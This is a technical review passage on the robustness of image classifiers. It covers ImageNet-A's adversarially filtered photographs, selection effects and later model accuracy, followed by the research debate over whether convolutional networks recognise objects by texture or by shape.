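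Training on more labelled photographs improved a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A in one case out of three. A network that first learned to recognise scenes from the Places365 collection scored 1.56%. Another, trained further on 80% of ImageNet-A, scored below 2% on the remaining 20%. A third, trained on about 14 million photographs in 21,000 classes, scored 11.41%.

Changing the network made a larger difference. ResNet-152, which has three times as many layers as ResNet-50, scored 6.1%, and a version of it with redesigned building blocks scored 22.4%. DeiT-base, a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, scored highest at 28.2%, and a smaller version scored 19%. Hendrycks and colleagues caution that part of the transformers' advantage may come from their training, which used an augmentation method that had raised ResNet-50's score by about four points.

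### Background, colour and overgeneralised parts

After viewing tens of thousands of candidate photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues described several recurring errors, one of which is labeling the background. A classifier learns to connect a whole image with one label, so it can come to associate that label with things that often appear near the object. Snow alone can lead to the label "shovel", a feeder to "hummingbird", and leafy branches to "capuchin", a kind of monkey.

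Other errors come from colour and texture. In one test the network labelled an image "banana" with high confidence, but gave the correct label after the researchers changed the colours. Networks also overgeneralise from visual patterns, labelling thin radiating lines as a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders) and bicycles or even plain circles as a tricycle. Some predictions are also unstable. Across different frames of a swimming alligator, the label changed between unrelated classes such as cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

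These descriptions come from looking at the errors, and Hendrycks and colleagues did not count how often each kind occurs. Li and colleagues made a rough count of errors linked to the background. They drew 100 photographs at random from ImageNet-A and highlighted the parts of each image that contributed most to ResNeXt-50's label. The network got 94 of them wrong, and in about 70% of those, the highlighted area did not overlap the object at all, though the researchers judged the overlap by eye.

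Background matters much less for object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label the boxes separately. In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) applied adversarial filtering to EfficientDet-D7, a detector that can label 80 kinds of object. Unlike the ImageNet-A filter, theirs required a wrong label with more than 80% confidence. Five people then checked each candidate and discarded objects that were blurred, partly hidden or otherwise hard to make out, which left 7,934 photographs. The detector had labelled a shark as an airplane, a coin as a clock and a moth as an umbrella. The researchers replaced the backgrounds of objects and found that the label seldom depended on the background. They also shuffled small patches inside the box, and the results suggested that the detector relied heavily on local texture. Background probably misleads a detector less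 than a classifier because the detector labels what is inside the box, while the classifier has to label the whole picture.

### Calibration on filtered photographs

In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues measured calibration on ImageNet-A in two ways. The first is a variant of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so that large gaps count for more. The second tracks how a classifier's accuracy changes as it answers more images, starting with those on which it is most confident. Charts of both measures compare networks of different sizes, and networks with and without a component that weighs features by their importance.

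The accuracies alone imply poor calibration. A network that is right on 2% of the photographs would be calibrated only if its average confidence were also about 2%, barely above the 0.5% it would give each class if it spread its confidence evenly across all 200.

However, the filter causes some of that gap. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier makes some errors at 80% confidence, and on a test set of only those errors it would have 80% confidence and zero accuracy. ResNet-50's confidence on ImageNet-A is therefore weak evidence about its calibration in general. The distortion is smaller for other networks and depends on how often they make the same mistakes as ResNet-50.

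### Shared errors and the selection effect

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that computer vision models have shared weaknesses. One objection is that they selected photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, so the set might show only weaknesses peculiar to that network.

The fresh ResNet-50 rules out the simplest form of this objection, that the errors were accidents of the two filtering networks' weights. If they had been, it should have recovered most of its usual accuracy of 90% or more, but it reached only 2.17%. AlexNet and DenseNet-121 also failed, so the errors carry over to other designs. By contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues mention that in language tasks, even a weaker model did not reliably fail on the questions that another model got wrong.

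Still, the choice of ResNet-50 affected the scores. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models on many test sets. On sets of new photographs that nobody had filtered against a model, such as ObjectNet, a model's accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test predicted its accuracy on the new photographs well. On ImageNet-A, because ResNet-50 was the filter, models with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 were all close to chance, and accuracy rose steeply above that level. Any model somewhat better than ResNet-50 will therefore seem to have improved dramatically on ImageNet-A, even if it has improved only modestly on photographs in general.

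The later *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) shows the same effect with a different filter. It contains 10,980 images, mostly from existing test sets, that one version of CLIP had mislabelled. That model was the best of six on ImageNet-A, but on ImageNet-Hard it scored 1.86%, less than AlexNet's 7.34%. EfficientNet-L2, a very large convolutional network, reached 39%. A model's rank on a filtered set depends partly on whether that model, or a closely related one, was used as the filter.

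The detectors that Lau and colleagues tested fit this pattern too. Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well they find and name objects. EfficientDet-D7 fell from 53.4 on a standard test to 13.6 on the filtered photographs (a 74.5% loss), while Faster R-CNN, an older detector, fell from 21.2 to 13.5 (36.3%). Lau and colleagues take this as a sign that newer detectors are no more robust than older ones. But the comparison put EfficientDet-D7 at a disadvantage, because the test consisted of photographs on which that detector had made confident errors. Five other detectors also dropped to between 10 and 15, which is better evidence that the weakness is common. Part of every drop comes from objects that are not among the 80 kinds the detectors were trained to find. Without those objects, EfficientDet-D7 scored 26.6, still only about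 half its score on the standard test.

The networks that failed on ImageNet-A were mostly trained on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues studied natural distribution shifts, which are differences between training and test photographs that don't come from editing images. They found that training on larger and more varied collections was the only measure that helped on several kinds of shift. It did not always help, since one network trained on 300 million images did no better on the new photographs than its ordinary accuracy predicted. ImageNet-A therefore seems to expose a weakness of networks trained on ImageNet rather than a limit on neural networks in general.

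### Small objects, cropping and zooming

Li and colleagues noticed that the objects in ImageNet-A are often small and that their surroundings are cluttered or unusual. Stingrays in ImageNet are mostly in water, for example, while some of those in ImageNet-A lie on a shore. To measure the effect, they had ten volunteers draw a box around the object in each photograph, then gave the networks only the contents of the box. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25.17%, and that of the best network trained only on ImageNet rose from 44.73% to 59.63%.

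Cropping removes the background, but it also enlarges the object, because the crop fills the whole input. Li and colleagues separated the two effects by feeding ResNet-50 the cropped objects at roughly their original size. Accuracy was then 16.94%, so removing the background accounts for about two thirds of the gain and enlargement for the rest. Enlargement mattered most for small objects. In 868 photographs, the object's longer side covers at most 28 pixels when the photograph is reduced to the network's usual input of 224 by 224. Doubling the input size raised accuracy on these from 7.6% to 27.5%.

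Taesiri and colleagues resized each photograph to 36 scales and cropped it at nine positions per scale, which gave 324 versions. They counted a photograph as solvable if the network labelled at least one version correctly. This raised ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A from 0.21% to 66.68%, and CLIP's from 71.28% to 98.45%.

This measure is very generous. The researchers point out that random guessing without repeats would reach 100%, since 324 guesses cover all 200 classes. With repeats, guessing would succeed about 80% of the time, which is more than ResNet-50 scored. The figures for the 36 most useful versions are more informative, because guessing would reach only 18%. ResNet-50 scored 55.68% and CLIP 97.16%. But the researchers used the correct labels to identify those versions, and a classifier in use doesn't have those labels.

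A simpler test avoids this problem by enlarging every photograph and keeping its centre, without using the label. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%, because the objects in ImageNet-A tend to be near the centre. Taesiri and colleagues warn that a model could improve on the set by concentrating on the middle of the picture, without getting better at recognising unusual objects.

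The crops therefore explain a good part of the errors, but far from all of them. ResNet-50 was wrong on three out of four photographs even when they were cropped to a box that a person had drawn around the object. The cropped object may be at an odd angle, partly hidden or badly lit, and Li and colleagues saw the same mistakes in shape and texture that Hendrycks and colleagues had described.

### Doubtful labels and the human score

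Li and colleagues dropped 127 photographs, or 1.7% of the set, because they showed objects from more than one class or because the volunteers could not find the object even when they knew the label. One photograph labeled "ambulance" contained no ambulance. Photographs like these are too rare to explain an accuracy of 2%, but they matter more for a model that gets most of the set right.

The estimate of 90% human accuracy also looks less secure after a test by Li and colleagues. They made a harder subset of 3,286 photographs, ImageNet-A-Plus, by excluding very small objects, cropping away most of the background and keeping only the photographs that ResNet-50 still got wrong. Four young adults studied three training photographs of each class and then had to label at least 90% of a sample of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. Two failed. The other two scored 79.5% and 76.7% on 600 photographs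 from the subset, and both mislabelled the same 47 (nearly 8%), so not every image in the subset is easy. The best network scored 49.57% on the subset. People are clearly ahead, but two people are a small sample.

Doubtful labels are a bigger problem in ImageNet-Hard, because a mislabelled photograph is likely to be counted as misclassified in all 324 attempts and so stay in the set. Taesiri and colleagues removed more than 2,000 questionable images after 41 people helped to check them, and still estimate that 14.7% of the remaining labels are wrong, so the classifiers' real accuracy on this set is probably somewhat higher than it appears.

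### The accuracy record since 2019

The results on ImageNet-A come from several papers with different input sizes and training methods, so small differences between them mean little.

| Model (year) | Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (2015) | ImageNet | 2.17% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 with extra training | 14 million labelled photographs, then ImageNet | 11.41% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
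| DeiT-base (2020) | ImageNet | 28.2% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp (2020) | ImageNet | 44.7% | Li and colleagues |
| The same network inside an object detector (2021) | ImageNet | 53.95% | Li and colleagues |
| EfficientNet-L2 (2020) | ImageNet and at least 300 million other images | 83.7% | Li and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (2021) | Images and captions from the web | 71.28% | Taesiri and colleagues |

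Changes in architecture and training method raised the accuracy of networks trained only on ImageNet from 2% to about 45%. About 6.6 points of that gain came from AdvProp, a training method that adds slightly altered photographs as extra examples. Higher resolution also helps. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 3.91% when Li and colleagues retrained it on images of 800 by 600 pixels, and EfficientNet-B7 uses images of 600 by 600.

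The highest scores came from models trained on much larger datasets. CLIP learned from captions, but EfficientNet-L2 scored higher without them, so language supervision is not necessary for a good result. It is less clear how much of EfficientNet-L2's score comes from the extra data rather than from its size and resolution. Li and colleagues say that the extra images were 3.5 billion from Instagram, but Taori and colleagues describe a Google collection of 300 million.

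Li and colleagues raise a further doubt about all such models. ImageNet-A comes from public websites, and a training set collected from the web may draw on the same sources. A model trained on the same or similar photographs would then have an advantage on ImageNet-A that doesn't show much about how it handles unfamiliar scenes.

More recent work suggests that training methods matter even when the data stay the same. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) started from a standard CLIP-type model and changed its training step by step, keeping the same 2.3 billion images and captions and the same amount of computation. They tracked accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test and average accuracy over six test sets, including that test, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Raising the final resolution from 224 to 336 pixels added 0.5 points on ImageNet but 1.4 to the average. This and four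 other changes, such as larger batches of training images, together raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.1 points and the average by 5. On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, increasing model size also helped more with the new method than with the original. Their largest model, with 2 billion weights, averaged 86.6% over the six sets. This average does not give its accuracy on ImageNet-A alone, but it could hardly be so high if the model still failed on most of those photographs.

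### The 2026 audit

Not all recent models score well on ImageNet-A. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 models trained on images and text. The versions of CLIP with adversarial training, which is extra training against tiny pixel changes, scored an average of 34.17% on ImageNet-A, below standard CLIP. They were comparable to standard CLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so a normal test would not reveal the weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier found that adversarial training also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A, though by less. SigLIP 2, a newer relative of CLIP from Google, was the most accurate model in nearly all of the audit's tests.

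Jia and colleagues also produced heatmaps of the image areas that mattered most to each model. In cluttered ImageNet-A photographs, these areas were spread out and poorly centred on the object for both kinds of CLIP and for BLIP-2, a model that can answer questions about images. The areas for SigLIP 2 were closer to the object. Jia and colleagues think this may come from training on harder examples, but they did not test it. Background clutter therefore remains a plausible cause of errors in models with far more training data than ResNet-50 had.

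The audit also tested a few vision-language models, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to write questions about the ImageNet-A photographs. Accuracy was lower than on ordinary photographs, and models built on SigLIP encoders had the smallest drop. The generated questions may contain errors, and all 22 models in the audit are openly available, so it does not cover the strongest commercial systems of 2026. Like most work on ImageNet-A, the audit reported accuracy but not how confident the models were when they were wrong.

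## A cat with elephant skin: texture against shape

Many confident errors on fooling images and filtered photographs seem to happen because models respond to an object's surface rather than its form. Red stitching on white was enough for the label "baseball", and Lau and colleagues found that their detector relied heavily on local texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise objects more by texture or by shape. Until then, most researchers had assumed that these networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. The paper defines texture as a pattern whose statistics are the same all over a region, such as fur, and shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, not only its silhouette.

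### How the cue-conflict images are made

Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture by turning pictures of objects into black silhouettes and line drawings, which they showed to people and to AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The networks did much worse than people on the silhouettes and worse still on the drawings. But they might have failed only because their training images included nothing like a line drawing, so the researchers needed images that looked more like photographs, with the shape of one object and the texture of another.

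The researchers collected 160 pictures of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories. Five categories are animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five are vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six are household objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). They also collected 48 texture pictures, three per category. For an animal, this was usually a close-up of skin or fur. A bottle has no distinctive surface, so its texture picture showed many bottles side by side. They replaced any picture that any of the four networks misclassified, so a network that failed to name the texture of a combined image had still recognised the original texture picture.

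They combined the pictures by style transfer, a technique that gives one image the visual style of another. The program repeatedly adjusts the pixels of a new image until a trained network responds to it in two required ways. At each position, the responses should resemble those to the object picture, which preserves the outline of the cat. The other requirement concerns how often the network's filters respond together. If Fᵢ(p) is the response of filter i at position p, the program calculates

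Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢ(p) · Fⱼ(p)

for each pair of filters i and j, and brings these values close to those of the texture picture. The sum runs over all positions, so it records which filters respond together but not where. The result is a cat covered in elephant skin.

Geirhos and colleagues made five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. They excluded from their analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture categories match, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture, because these contain no conflict.

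Ten people each looked at all 1,280 images, which took 47 minutes. Each trial showed a small fixation square, then the image, then a noise mask. The main text gives the viewing time as 300 milliseconds and the appendix as 200, and only the shorter time fits the stated trial length of 2.2 seconds. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. They were told that no answer was right or wrong and that they should click on the category they saw, guessing if unsure. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. The researchers mapped ImageNet's classes to the same categories for the networks, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

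### Shape bias and the first results

The usual summary of such an experiment is the shape bias:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

where N_shape is the number of images for which the answer names the shape category and N_texture the number for which it names the texture category. Answers that name neither are dropped. If an observer names the shape on 300 images, the texture on 600 and something else on 300, the shape bias is 300 / 900, or 33%.

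People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Three other networks trained on ImageNet, one very deep, one very wide and one very compact, also gave mostly texture answers, as did a network trained on Open Images, a different photograph collection.

ResNet-50 labelled the cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence. Its next choices were "indri", a kind of lemur, at 26.4% and "black swan" at 9.6%. The other 997 classes, including all the cat classes, shared about 0.1%. It labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence, and the elephant skin alone "Indian elephant" with 81.4%.

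In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues asked another ten people to ignore the textures, and their answers hardly differed from those given under neutral instructions. A third group tried to ignore the shapes and name the textures, but still had a shape bias of about 70%, according to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024). Perhaps people find it very hard to disregard an outline, though they may also have had trouble recognising some of the textures.

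Geirhos and colleagues also made conflict images without style transfer, by cutting silhouettes out of texture pictures. People again mostly named the shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker. The researchers consider these images harder to interpret because they separate shape and texture less clearly. Still, the size of the networks' bias depends partly on how the experimenter combines the two cues.

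### Retraining on repainted photographs

To find out whether a convolutional network can learn to rely on shape, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet photograph was repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A lemur kept its outline but might have the brushwork of a landscape, so its surface no longer helped to identify it. They used a faster style transfer method than they had for the test images, so that a network could not do well on the test just by getting used to one method's output.

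ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81% after training on the repainted photographs. The architecture had not changed, so the initial low shape bias must have come from the training.

The retrained network was less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, classifying 60.2% correctly compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both collections together and then further on ordinary photographs raised accuracy to 76.7%, slightly above the standard network. The same mixed training also raised the score of an object detector built on the network from 70.7 to 75.1 out of 100.

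Geirhos and colleagues argued that relying on shape makes recognition more robust, since noise, rain and snow disturb a surface more than an outline. The retrained network withstood most of the distortions in their first set better than the standard one, though not blur. On a benchmark of 15 other kinds of image corruption, its error score was 77.3, slightly worse than the standard network's 76.7. The network trained on both collections had the lowest error, at 69.3. A higher shape bias therefore doesn't by itself make a network more robust.

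### Where the preference for texture comes from

A network can do well on ImageNet by processing small pieces of each image separately. Brendel and Bethge, who also worked on the cue-conflict experiment, had built BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 in which each unit takes input from only a small square of the image. The network adds up the evidence from all the squares and cannot learn how distant parts fit together. In the accuracy figures below, an answer is correct if the right label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels.

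| Network | Square seen at a time | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | no such limit | 92.9% | 79.0% |

Each network in the last column was trained on the repainted photographs. Using only squares of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show most objects, a network can reach 70% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 10% on repainted ones. Training rewards correct labels regardless of how the network reaches them, so if a network can succeed using textures such as fur and feathers, training does little to make it learn outlines.

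Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether the design of these networks makes texture easier to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images with conflicting cues, giving some copies shape labels and others texture labels. In one set of images, each large letter was made up of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of tiny S's. The two tasks differ only in scale, so in principle they are equally difficult. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with less data and training time.

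Hermann and colleagues then examined the standard ImageNet training procedure, which normally cuts a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it to fill the input. This adds variety, but a piece may show a patch of a dog's flank without its outline. When they used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Shape bias also rose in AlexNet, VGG-16 and a fourth network. All four became less accurate on ImageNet, with ResNet-50 falling from 76.6% to 70.7%.

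Other changes to the training photographs had larger effects when combined. The researchers distorted the colours, then added blur and noise, required each crop to cover at least 64% of the photograph, applied the changes more often and finally trained for three times as long.

| Training of ResNet-50 (each row adds to the one above) | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% |
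| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The share of all test images on which the network named the shape rose from 11.7% to 38.3%, and the share on which it named the texture fell from 48.4% to 23.3%. In both cases, it named neither on almost 40% of the images, and the shape bias excludes those images.

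The training objective, the task the network learns, mattered less. A ResNet-50 that first learned to tell how far a photograph had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels in the usual way. SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to match two altered versions of the same photograph, reached 37.0%. But a network trained on labels with SimCLR's alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain most of that gain.

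Architecture had a small effect too. A ResNet-50 with its convolutions replaced by attention, the operation that vision transformers use, scored 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the matching convolutional network. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored between 14.9% and 36.7%.

The networks still contained information about shape. Hermann and colleagues froze an ImageNet-trained AlexNet and trained a simple classifier on the output of its last convolutional layer. The classifier identified the shape of a conflict image with 77.9% accuracy and its texture with 65.6%. The same test on ResNet-50 gave 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape accuracy fell in the layers closer to the final label, so part of the texture bias arises in the layers that turn extracted features into a class.

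### Shape bias in later models

Models have since come much closer to people on this measure. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) compared 52 classifiers from an existing collection with CLIP, very large vision transformers and the text-to-image models Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti.

A picture generator has no list of labels, so the researchers had to derive a classification from it. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. The researchers added random noise to a test image and had the model reconstruct the clean image once for each category, with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a cat". They repeated this at different noise levels t and scored each category k by the average of

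w(t) · ‖x − x̂ₖ‖²,

where x is the test image, x̂ₖ is the reconstruction for category k, and the weight w(t) is larger when there is less noise. The category with the lowest score becomes the label. Parti produces an image piece by piece and can calculate directly how probable the test image is given each prompt.

Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti 92%, while individual people ranged from 92% to 99%. Imagen's errors also matched people's better than those of any earlier model. All three generators recognised rotated images much less well than people did. Classifying a picture by reconstructing it for every category is also too slow for practical use.

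Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise was responsible. Random noise hides fine detail more than coarse structure, and most texture consists of fine detail, so a model that learns from noisy images has to rely on larger forms. Across the models they studied, shape bias correlated with accuracy on blurred images (r = 0.59). To test the idea, they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with the same kind of noise added, which raised its shape bias from 21% to 57%. When they also added noise to the test images, its shape bias reached 78%.

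These gains did not make the network better at recognising objects. Its average accuracy on 17 sets of distorted or unusual images was 56% with standard training, 57% after training with noise, and 43% when the test images were noisy too. A network's shape bias can rise because it gives fewer texture answers, even if it doesn't give many more correct answers.

The table lists these results with the earlier ones. Figures for the same kind of network vary slightly between papers because training and scoring differ.

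| Model | Shape bias | What changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary ImageNet | 22% | nothing (reference) | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 on repainted photographs | 81% | data | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 with altered photographs | 62% | data, longer training | Hermann and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 with attention | 20% | architecture | Hermann and colleagues |
| ViT-L, trained on about 14 million photographs | 42% | architecture, size, data | Jaini and colleagues |
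| ViT-22B, trained on 4 billion images | 87% | architecture, size, data | Jaini and colleagues |
| CLIP with one prompt | 80% | architecture, data, objective | Jaini and colleagues |
| CLIP with 80 prompts | 57% | architecture, data, objective | Jaini and colleagues |
| Imagen | 99% | architecture, data, objective | Jaini and colleagues |

Where researchers changed one thing at a time, the data had the largest effect and architecture the smallest. ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, and the generators scored very high, but several things changed at once in these models, and Jaini and colleagues say they cannot attribute the differences to a single factor. The two CLIP rows describe the same trained network. Its score differed by 23 points depending on whether the researchers described each category with one phrase or averaged over 80 phrases, a larger difference than most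 changes of architecture produced.

Gavrikov and colleagues tested vision-language models, including GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 and many open models of the time, by asking each which of 16 lettered options best described the image. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, and most results were similar when the models wrote a short caption instead. Many of these models use CLIP as their image encoder, and CLIP's own shape bias in this study was about 60%. Connecting it to a language model changed shape bias by between −9.5 and +7.4 points, so the language model has some effect on whether shape or texture prevails.

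The wording of the question also affects the result. Asking a model to identify the texture lowered its shape bias, while asking for the shape usually made little difference, probably because shape was already its default. When another program optimised the prompts to change shape bias, that of InternVL-Chat 1.1, an open model, ranged from 49% to 72% with little change in accuracy. No prompt raised a model's shape bias to the human level. All these models are several generations old, so their scores are not a guide to the systems of 2026.

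Some recent work again changes the training data rather than the size of the model. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) trains networks on images presented to imitate how human vision develops. Its largest training set had 1.5 million images, about as many as ImageNet and far fewer than the billions used to train ViT-22B. The paper reports the median of the 16 categories' shape biases instead of a single figure over all answers, so its scores are not directly comparable with those in the table.

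### Burgert and colleagues' objections

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the original conclusion and identifies three flaws in the cue-conflict experiment.

Style transfer copies colour and small contours along with the surface pattern, so a boat with "chair texture" may contain recognisable pieces of chairs. A network that labels the image "chair" could be responding to the shapes of those pieces rather than to their texture.

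Another flaw is that the texture covers the whole picture, including the background, because the sums Gᵢⱼ ignore position. A convolutional network pools evidence from all over the image, so more of the image favours the texture category than the shape category. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports this objection. When its experiments kept the texture only inside the object, ordinary networks gained about as much on the shape measure as networks retrained on stylised images had gained on the standard test.

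Burgert and colleagues also think that the experiment made people more likely to answer by shape. Participants answered by clicking icons that showed the silhouette of each category, so someone who was unsure after seeing a picture for a fifth of a second could match its outline to an icon.

They also argue that, apart from these flaws, a conflict experiment measures the wrong thing. When two cues conflict, the network may follow the more conspicuous one even if it doesn't normally need that cue. They therefore weakened one cue at a time, without changing the image's class, and measured how much accuracy fell.

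Their test set had 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, mostly those that a ResNet-50 had labelled most confidently. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shapes, such as a wheel or an ear. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine variation but leaves strong edges largely intact, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale.

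Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds. They chose from an alphabetical list of category names, without icons, and could also click "not clear". A network was counted as correct only if it gave the right category more than 50% of its total confidence. The researchers report nearly the same pattern when they took the highest-scoring category as the network's answer.

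The table gives the accuracy that people and networks kept, as a share of their accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
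| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP with a ViT encoder | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 with standard training kept about 80% of its accuracy when they reduced texture but only 28% when they broke up local shape. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. With the same architecture, better training raised the 28% to 62%. ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network from the 2020s, reached 65%, and CLIP came closest to people, with 76%. Training does not explain all of the differences, since EfficientNet and some other small networks remained highly dependent on local shape.

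Burgert and colleagues still found ResNet-50 more dependent on texture than people are. It lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the filter weakened the texture, while people lost about a fiftieth. The filter left roughly half of the measured texture in place, so removing all of it would probably have caused a larger loss. The test of local shape shuffles pieces of the image, which creates artificial edges that may confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They add that modern training often hides or mixes parts of images, which may simply have accustomed the newer networks to such damage.

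Part of the disagreement is over what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted a crowd of bottles as texture, although each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would call much of the same information local shape. Both results fit a network that relies heavily on small parts of an image and less than people do on how those parts are arranged. Burgert and colleagues undermine the stronger claim that convolutional networks by their nature recognise objects by surface pattern.

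### A second critique in 2026

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, agree that ResNet-50 does not rely strongly on texture. They criticise the suppression method for not fully accounting for fine texture cues, but their main criticism is of the original test. They had 88 people each label 100 pictures, half by shape and half by texture. For the pictures taken from the cue-conflict experiment, people agreed fairly well on the shapes, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.73, but much less on the textures, with a kappa of 0.29 (1 means complete agreement and 0 no more than chance). If people cannot reliably identify the textures, their shape bias of 95.9% partly reflects how few texture answers they could give.

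The networks had trouble with the images too. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose from all their labels, the networks named the shape on 4% of the images and the texture on 21%. When the networks could choose only from the test's categories, they named the shape on 20% and the texture on 30%. On these averages, the shape bias would be 16% in the first case and 40% in the second, for the same networks and images. Kim and colleagues add that shape bias doesn't measure how well a model recognises anything. A model that names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has the same shape bias as one that names them on 80% and 20%.

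Their replacement test uses separate pictures for the two cues, from ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberry. For each picture they find the position r of the correct label in the model's full ranking and take 1/r, so that first place scores 1, second 0.5 and hundredth 0.01. The average over the shape pictures measures sensitivity to shape, and the average over the texture pictures measures sensitivity to texture. The shape average divided by the sum of the two averages replaces the shape bias. On this measure ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

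The new and old figures can both be right, because a network may recognise shapes and textures equally well in separate pictures and still give the texture answer when both appear together. Kim and colleagues also judged their test partly by whether it ranked training methods as they expected, which makes it weaker evidence against those expectations. The test does help explain a puzzling result. On the cue-conflict images, adversarial training raised shape bias more than methods designed to do so, but the separate scores showed no increase in sensitivity to either cue. The higher ratio therefore did not mean that these networks recognised shapes better.

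### Texture and confident errors

Reliance on local features explains much about which wrong label a classifier gives to a fooling image. It plausibly also causes some of the errors on ordinary photographs that show an unusual surface or a familiar pattern in the wrong place.

Texture bias is a poor explanation for most of the errors on ImageNet-A. Training on repainted photographs nearly quadrupled ResNet-50's shape bias but added only 0.13 points to its accuracy there. A classifier that relies on outlines still has to pick which object in a cluttered scene to label. Adversarial training also raised the shape-bias score, but it lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A.

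Shape bias also does not measure confidence, because the formula only counts answers. An "elephant" at 30% confidence counts as much as one at 99%. The cat with elephant skin is also an odd example of an error, since participants in the experiment were told that no answer was wrong and the picture contains evidence for both animals. It is harder to defend ResNet-50 giving almost no confidence to the cat classes while giving 9.6% to a black swan.

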